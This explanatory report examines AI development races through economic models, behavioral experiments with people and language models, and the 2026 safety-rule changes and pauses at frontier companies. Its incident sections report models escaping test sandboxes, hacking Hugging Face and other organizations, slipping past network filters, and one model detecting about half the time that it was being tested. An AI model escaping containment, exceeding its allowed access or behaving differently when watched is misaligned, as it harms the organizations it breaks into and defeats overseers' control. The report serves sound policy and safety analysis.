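The delay costs that company r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also reduces the company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds. A company will accept the month only if V/N is at least as large as these costs, which means

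V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, nobody loses ground and the hazard falls by all of V, so the month is worth taking whenever

V ≥ r

With three companies, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a month's delay must be worth about 8.3% before a racing company accepts it, compared with 0.25% under the common rule. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3%, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for the prize for 7.5.

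| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The unlimited rule nearly halts capability research. It lengthens the period by less than a factor of four only because Gan assumes the companies' computing power keeps doubling every six months. A slowdown that discouraged investment in data centers would last longer. The 12-month version is closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

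How much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule the contest explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If companies first have to count all the hazard they add, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest then explains only 39% of the gap. The contest and the undercounting of hazard reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the hazard it adds gives every benefit of speed three times the weight. The contest explains 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders.

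One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the same limit would bring if it applied to all three companies.

Gan also finds that the companies would slow down to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and every advance would expose all of them to the same hazard at the same time. This is an idealized case, since a company can keep a head start by publishing late or withholding some of its research, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. The only catastrophe in the model is AI escaping its developers' control, so Gan doesn't count the harm that criminals might do with published findings.

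### The White House Accord, and a lower starting risk

Gan applied his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it will not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

The audits might still make the race safer. If they led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though racing companies would respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 75%. That risk is slightly lower than if one company nearly halted, so the Accord could do some good if it changed spending that much. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

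All these results start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan treats as the top of a plausible range. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%. The contest then explains 69% of the gap if he removes it first but 44% on average, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause on average. He gives no figures at this level for one company's restraint or for the Accord, but his reason for thinking that the Accord will not slow anyone doesn't depend on the starting risk.

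The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the size of the prize. None of these numbers is a forecast, and the comparisons between policies are more useful than the percentages. Gan's paper is a working paper, and he discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, though he takes responsibility for the results.

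### Do the models assume the race they describe?

One possible objection to these models is that they assume the race they claim to find. This is partly true of Gan's model, as he acknowledges. He assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The speed of the race is therefore an input, and his finding is how strong the contest has to be to produce that speed.

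He chose a value of κ under which a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, but no direct measurement supports that value. If a lead mattered half as much, the companies would spend only 8% on capability research, take 29 months and face a 49% risk. Rajan doubts that a lead would last, which suggests a low κ, though the speed of a real race depends on what companies believe a lead is worth.

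The contest also isn't necessary when the starting risk is below about 12%, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push Gan's companies past the speed he assumed. He mentions that AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe lie between 5% and 10%, although those aren't estimates for a race at full speed. If the true figure were that low, a company might hurry even if it didn't care about winning, and critics would be wrong to blame rivalry for most of the haste.

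Most of these authors also assume that safety slows a company down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and Han and colleagues make careless developers faster. Amodei's "Race to the Top" implies the opposite, that a careful team gains ground by being careful. None of the models can settle whether that happens, because they include no way for customers or recruits to reward safety.

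The companies in these models know how dangerous their work is, but real founders have to guess, and overconfident ones may guess too low. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh, two companies facing a hazard of 10% a year could sustain pacing. If both believed the hazard was 4%, they would race and think they were right to. People may not respond much to the level of danger anyway. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with a simple race game in which falling behind influenced players more than the size of the risk did.

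Some assumptions make the models too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh assume that companies care only about their own profits, and they point out that pacing would be easier if companies also cared about harm to society. Founders who sincerely fear human extinction should therefore slow down sooner than the model predicts. But founders who care mainly about keeping AGI away from a particular rival have high enmity, which makes them less safe than companies that only want money.

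### When companies would slow down by themselves

A company might slow down to set an example for its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can commit convincingly to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. Gan finds that the effect depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies, N. When the companies are about level, a small act of restraint leads rivals to slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would be worth without the prize. Otherwise, they speed up. Setting an example is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded industry, because the prize has to be more than three times that worth with three companies and more than fifteen times with five.

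Gan also thinks that companies would break a voluntary pledge to slow down together, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh show that such a pledge can hold if the danger is high enough and cheating is discovered soon enough. They disagree mainly because the companies in Gan's model choose one rate of research for the whole period, so they can never punish a cheater. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to cheating by racing again, and this threat deters them from cheating.

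People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. An online essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible because the level of danger determines which game the companies are playing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that start level at the safety threshold and can see each other's progress are never in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to pace or race forever. Either they both prefer racing, or pacing is an equilibrium. Pacing can still fail if the companies keep their progress secret, if the frontier is already too far above the threshold, or if a company believes the other will race no matter what.

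## Experiments in which people and language models play a development race

The mathematical models assume that companies calculate their own interests correctly. To see what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online, asked them to act as rival companies, and paid them according to how well they played. The game is a simplified version of the race that Han and colleagues had analyzed mathematically. A larger team that included both researchers then had language models play it.

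### How to play

Two anonymous players each run a company. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing what the other is choosing. Safe moves a company one step forward and Unsafe moves it one and a half steps. Each choice also earns points straight away:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

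Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has taken more steps by the end wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players share the prize.

The cost of playing Unsafe comes at the end, when the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback is

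maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds)

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. Suppose Anna and Ben play nine rounds in the 60% condition. Anna chooses Unsafe in six of them, and Ben chooses it in three of those six. Anna finishes with 12 steps to Ben's 10.5 and wins. Her risk is 60% × 6/9 = 40%, so she has a 60% chance of keeping her 116.2 points (the prize plus 16.2 from the rounds) and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Ben's choices would give him a risk of 20%, but he keeps his 10.8 points for certain because he lost.

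Only the winner, or both players after a tie, can suffer a setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the study with language models, describes the rule the same way. A player who is too far behind to catch up can therefore play Unsafe without risking a setback. The rule is odd for a model of AI development, since a real company in second place can still cause an accident.

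The average earnings from always playing the same way show how much the maximum risk should matter:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones, so they have little reason to regret racing. At 60%, they would do much better if both played Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe in only one of nine rounds would beat an always-Safe rival by half a step, with a risk of only about 7%, so players would find it hard to trust a rival to stay Safe.

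At 90%, a player can score more by losing the race. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, someone who plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points on average. Matching the rival in every round leads to a tie and earns 6.8.

### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in May 2024, before collecting any data. Their main hypothesis was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both conditions.

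The researchers also expected people who liked risk to play Unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how people played. But one gamble with a top prize of £1.40 is a crude measure of attitude to risk, so the result doesn't rule out that such attitudes matter.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition later. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which a simple comparison suggests was more than chance. But the three conditions ran at different times, and their participants differed. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% condition, 43% in the 90% condition and 23% in the 60% condition. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People may have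 taken more risks when the danger was low, but the evidence is weak.

These results also fit the theory poorly. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players copy whichever strategies earn the most. According to Pham and colleagues, its main version predicts Unsafe play 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% of the time at 90%. Real players' behavior didn't change between the two. The model fits the data better when success has little influence on which strategies spread and players often switch at random, but then it explains much less about why people play as they do.

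### Copying a rival and falling behind

After neither prediction was supported, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. The coefficient in their full regression is 0.64, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by e^0.64, or about 1.9. That would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

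This pattern appears in all four of the main regressions that include the rival's last choice. It agrees with many earlier experiments on repeated games, in which people often copy the other player's previous move. The pattern is weaker in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. The coefficient there is 0.28 and only marginally significant (p = 0.057).

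The title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper emphasizes falling behind, but the evidence that falling behind makes people play Unsafe is weaker than the evidence for copying. The coefficients below show how the odds of playing Unsafe change with each step a player is ahead, so they should be negative if falling behind has this effect.

| Regression | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.106 | between 0.05 and 0.10 |
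| Simple, allowing for the player's first choice | +0.065 | above 0.10 |
| Full | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| Full, allowing for the player's first choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| Planned in advance | −0.286 | 0.064 |

Only one of the five passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and it barely does. The simplest regression points weakly in the other direction. The three negative coefficients also apply only when both players have just chosen Safe. The estimates in those three regressions suggest that when a player has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead is associated with slightly *more* Unsafe play.

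The effect could still be real. Playing Unsafe moves people ahead, so many of the leaders will be habitual Unsafe players, which could hide a tendency to take risks when behind. Controlling for a player's first choice partly corrects for such habits, and it moves the coefficient in the direction Fernández Domingos and Han expected in both the simple and the full regression.

They interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but the setback rule suggests another motive that would produce the same choices. Players who expected to lose may have realized they could collect an extra 1.4 points a round without much risk.

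### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues ran the race with seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. They compared the records of 60 players per model with those of 340 people. The paper's title calls the models "frontier", but five of the seven are small, cheap versions. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe, and the human average was near the middle of their range. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Sonnet 5 (22%), Opus 5 (33%) and GPT-5.4-nano (54%) chose it less often than people did, and the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

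The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over whole races, except that the human figures leave out the first round:

| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
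| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the strategy that would earn two identical players the most, since both playing Unsafe earns them slightly more when the risk is 10% and much less when it is 90%.

People were more varied than any one model. Pham and colleagues used software to group the opening rounds by similar sequences of moves, which produced eleven groups. All eleven included human players, while every Opus 5 record belonged to one of two. So even a model that matches the human average, as GPT-5.4-nano nearly does, is a poor substitute for a group of people.

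The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of what both people and Sonnet 5 did next. The gap between the players mattered more for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered more for two of the Gemini models. In a separate set of races, Pham and colleagues told models how much risk the executive they were playing would accept. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so it makes little sense to call one of these models cautious or reckless without specifying what it was told.

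They also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only the two GPT nano models.

| Share of Unsafe choices | Three companies | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

In most of the mathematical models, danger increases with the number of rivals, but neither row shows a steady rise. Adding companies also changed the points for each round and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more rivals. Without any description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. With an executive described as bold, it played Unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because frequent Unsafe play puts a company in the lead, which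 also complicates the human results.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much weaker model from Alibaba. It could repeat the rules 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the effect of a move only 22% of the time and the expected earnings 17% of the time. When the same game was presented as a different story, the model's share of Unsafe choices rose from zero to as much as a third. A more capable model would probably do better, but that would need to be tested.

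### Risk-taking in other contests

Other researchers have studied people who are behind in contests unrelated to AI. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risks both when they were ranked and when they competed in a tournament. Students who were doing badly took more risks only in the tournament. This is some reason to think that experienced people in a competitive industry care about their position at least as much as the students who usually take part in experiments do.

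In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one of them already ahead. The participants' choices depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tended to succeed or fail together. When the risky strategies are linked in this way, a leader can protect the lead by copying the follower's choice. Two AI companies that gamble on the same technical approach are in roughly this position, so the leader may have a reason to take the same risk as its rival.

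Weightlifting competitions offer evidence from outside the laboratory, because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt before each lift. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that athletes just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking peaked at about sixth place and that athletes near the bottom chose safer lifts. If companies behaved the same way, those with a realistic chance of catching up would take the most risk, and those far behind might be fairly careful.

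In *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, data on professional teams did not support the theoretical prediction that those behind would gamble in the final stage. People who are behind may also try less hard. In a laboratory patent race, Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players put in the most effort when level, somewhat less when leading and the least when behind.

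### From a £2 prize to a frontier company

The race game is evidence that people cut corners in a race even when they aren't reckless. Ordinary participants, who knew their exact risk, played Unsafe more than half the time, and those who preferred risky gambles played it no more often than the others. If the copying is also real, one Unsafe choice can lead an otherwise careful rival to play Unsafe too.

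Founders' personalities may still matter. The participants had not chosen to start AI companies, and because they could see their risk on the screen, they had much less room than a real founder to be overconfident about it.

The experiment also can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, because everyone had a rival. Unsafe paid more in every round, so some people might have chosen it even if playing alone for a fixed prize. Camerer and Lovallo's market-entry experiment was better designed in this respect, because it varied the factor whose effect they wanted to measure.

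Another difference is that a setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas critics of AI companies worry mainly about harm to everyone else. If a stranger had stood to lose money instead, some players might have been more careful, and others less careful because their own money was not at risk.

Chief executives of frontier companies also have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations to consider, and they have years rather than 20 minutes to think. This could make them more careful than someone playing for £2. But they have billions of dollars at stake and may believe that the future of humanity depends on who wins, which could easily make them less careful. Rival executives can also talk to each other and make agreements, which the players could not do.

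Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce the pressure to match an unsafe rival, such as monitoring and credible commitments to safety. That is a reasonable inference from the copying, but they didn't test any of these policies and list them as subjects for future experiments. Han had funding for the project from the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But the paper reports its failed predictions prominently, which is some reassurance that the funding did not determine the results.

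### What it would take to confirm the findings

The findings about copying and falling behind are exploratory, meaning that the researchers noticed them after seeing the data. If a researcher makes twenty comparisons where no effect exists, on average one will still have a p-value below 0.05. The single significant result for race position, with a p-value of 0.048, could well be due to chance, but the evidence for copying is much less likely to be.

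To confirm either finding, researchers would need to state the prediction and choose one regression, then collect new data from enough participants to detect an effect of the expected size. Pham and colleagues reran the original regression on the original data and got almost identical coefficients. That is a useful check on the calculations, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way.

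A new experiment should also assign the supposed cause at random. Researchers could start some players a step behind, as Kassab and Xie did when they varied the starting positions in their patent race, and could pair others with a computer that plays Unsafe on a random schedule. They could add a condition with no rival to measure how much competition matters. They could also make losers face setbacks. If players who were behind still chose Unsafe more often when it could cost them their earnings, they would probably be trying to catch up, not just collecting points without risk.

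## What AI companies did under competition

Unlike players in the race game, AI companies can publish rules in advance about when they will stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this when they had less business to lose, and both have since loosened some of the rules, partly because of their rivals. But in the second half of 2026, both also stopped or postponed valuable work for safety reasons, which is much harder to explain by competition than the loosened rules are.

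### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It committed that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

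In most mathematical models of racing, this would be very useful, because it removes a competitor when the danger is greatest. OpenAI later cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome.

But nobody could have made OpenAI keep the promise. The company would decide for itself whether another project shared its values and how close that project was to AGI. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, which is a reason to keep competing.

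In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the clause. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That is reasonable, but OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, so it isn't clear whether the promise has lapsed. Altman gave no specific reason for leaving it out, which is awkward because he promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change.

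*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. This is weaker evidence that the company's views changed, since the one-sentence mission in its 2018 Charter didn't contain the word either.

### Safety rules with an exception for rivals

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in an area such as hacking, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must also have them during development.

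OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an exception for competition. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

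The case for this exception is that a safeguard does less good once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If one company already sells a model that writes malicious software on request, a second company that refuses such requests will mostly send criminals to the first. But every company can reason this way. Suppose company A releases a model with poor safeguards, and company B lowers its own to just above A's. Company C can then point to two careless rivals and lower its safeguards too. Each company could truthfully say that its own step added little to the overall risk, but the industry would have moved toward the standard of its least careful member.

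Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summed it up as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." Her summary leaves out the conditions, and OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment gives outsiders some chance to object. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced one so far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an analyst, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", and that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about a model with Critical capability.

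The 2025 update also changed how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which no longer required a large new training run, while experts continued to examine models in more depth. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, describes the automation as a way to speed up product development. That same month, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess its newest models, when it used to give them months. Fewer days need not mean less testing if software does more of it, but automated tests find only the kinds of danger their designers had in mind, and people exploring a new model may need weeks to find others.

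Anthropic loosened its rules too. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework of this kind. In it, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before building a model that needed the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of the third level, without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would trigger the fourth level, but it had originally promised early-warning tests for them too.

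The more important change came in February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. In version 3.0 of the policy, it dropped this commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This is close to the result of Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

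Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies helped create the pressure they now cite. If they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, he told Axios, "the race dynamic might not have escalated" (Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*). One defense of voluntary policies is that they let companies try out measures that governments can later require, which is useful even if a company changes its rules. That defense is fair for measures like testing procedures, but less convincing for a promise to pause, which matters most when rivals are close and the promise is hard to keep.

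### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran some of its models without their usual safeguards in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to test how well they could hack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models found a software vulnerability, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

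KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by three other companies. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta reported a case in August. Google admitted in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

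OpenAI and Anthropic then held back several pieces of work.

| What the company held back | Reason it gave | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face, and signs that a new model was very good at hacking | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Anthropic, August: some training of unreleased models | Claude's unauthorized actions in tests | Several weeks | Other training, existing products |
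| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days | ChatGPT and the service for developers |
| OpenAI, October: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's unauthorized behavior | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | Sales of earlier models |
| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research, sales of existing models |

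Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and trains the model by trial and error.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a separate reason for the August pause: early evidence that the unreleased model Astra might be Critical at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had already reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

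Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development for safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August, while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

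OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring may cost far more over time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power it requires at about 20%.

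On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, after adding safeguards. Rodriguez objects that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, because it detected about half the time that it was being tested. If she is right, the pause improved security around the model but didn't establish whether the model itself was trustworthy.

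The September pause began with a smaller incident on the 20th, when a model being trained to look up information found a gap in the network filters and used it to query a public chatbot. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the alarm reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run, even though it already penalized the model for escapes of this kind.

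OpenAI resumed training its top models on 1 October in an "offline world" of stored web pages with no live internet access, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. By then OpenAI had set AI agents to attack its own training systems, and they had found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" that gave models limited access to the internet. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities on 23 October. So OpenAI restarted before anyone had found all the vulnerabilities. Cutting off the internet made the remaining ones less dangerous, as long as the isolation held.

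OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of OpenAI holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI published the paper on 18 November, the day after it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers waited about eleven weeks between versions of Astra. Outsiders don't know how much of GPT-6.1 went into its successor, but skipping a version may have cost OpenAI no more than several weeks of sales.

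### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, though in mid-August only OpenAI appeared to be doing so. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's two statements could both be true, because the pause covered only part of its training. But the pause had probably begun while commentators were still describing Anthropic as the company that saw no need for one.

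Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. This is a better way to end a pause than setting a fixed date, if the criteria are strict and nobody relaxes them when a rival releases something.

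The delay Amodei announced on 30 November is different because he said no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. He wanted more time to improve the next model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

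The delay is smaller than it first appears. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The news was also about a month old. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, according to Tech Trenches.

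*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Safety research is exempt. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic gives up only the new model's advantage over the old one for two weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days, which suggests he doesn't think 14 is enough.

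Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and that nobody outside the company seems to check. The distinction can be hard to make even in good faith. For example, a new model that finds errors in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable.

### What a few weeks can cost

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, the delay uses up half its lead. He thinks the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

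The lead also changes hands quickly. The Next Web judged that Anthropic briefly became the clear leader in publicly available AI when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. OpenAI described Astra as the world's most intelligent model in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Three companies therefore held or claimed some kind of lead in a little over five months, though by different measures, and OpenAI and Google were praising their own products.

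When the lead changes hands this quickly, a company that loses it can more easily win it back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Yet Fable 5, the model that put Anthropic ahead in June, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime, but the four-month delay evidently didn't ruin the company.

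Gan's assumption that a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning by 2.5 gives another rough estimate of how much a delay would hurt a company's chances. If he is right, falling six weeks behind a single, evenly matched rival would lower a company's chance of winning from 50% to about 47%. That drop is small, but founders who expect the winner to take everything might still refuse to accept it.

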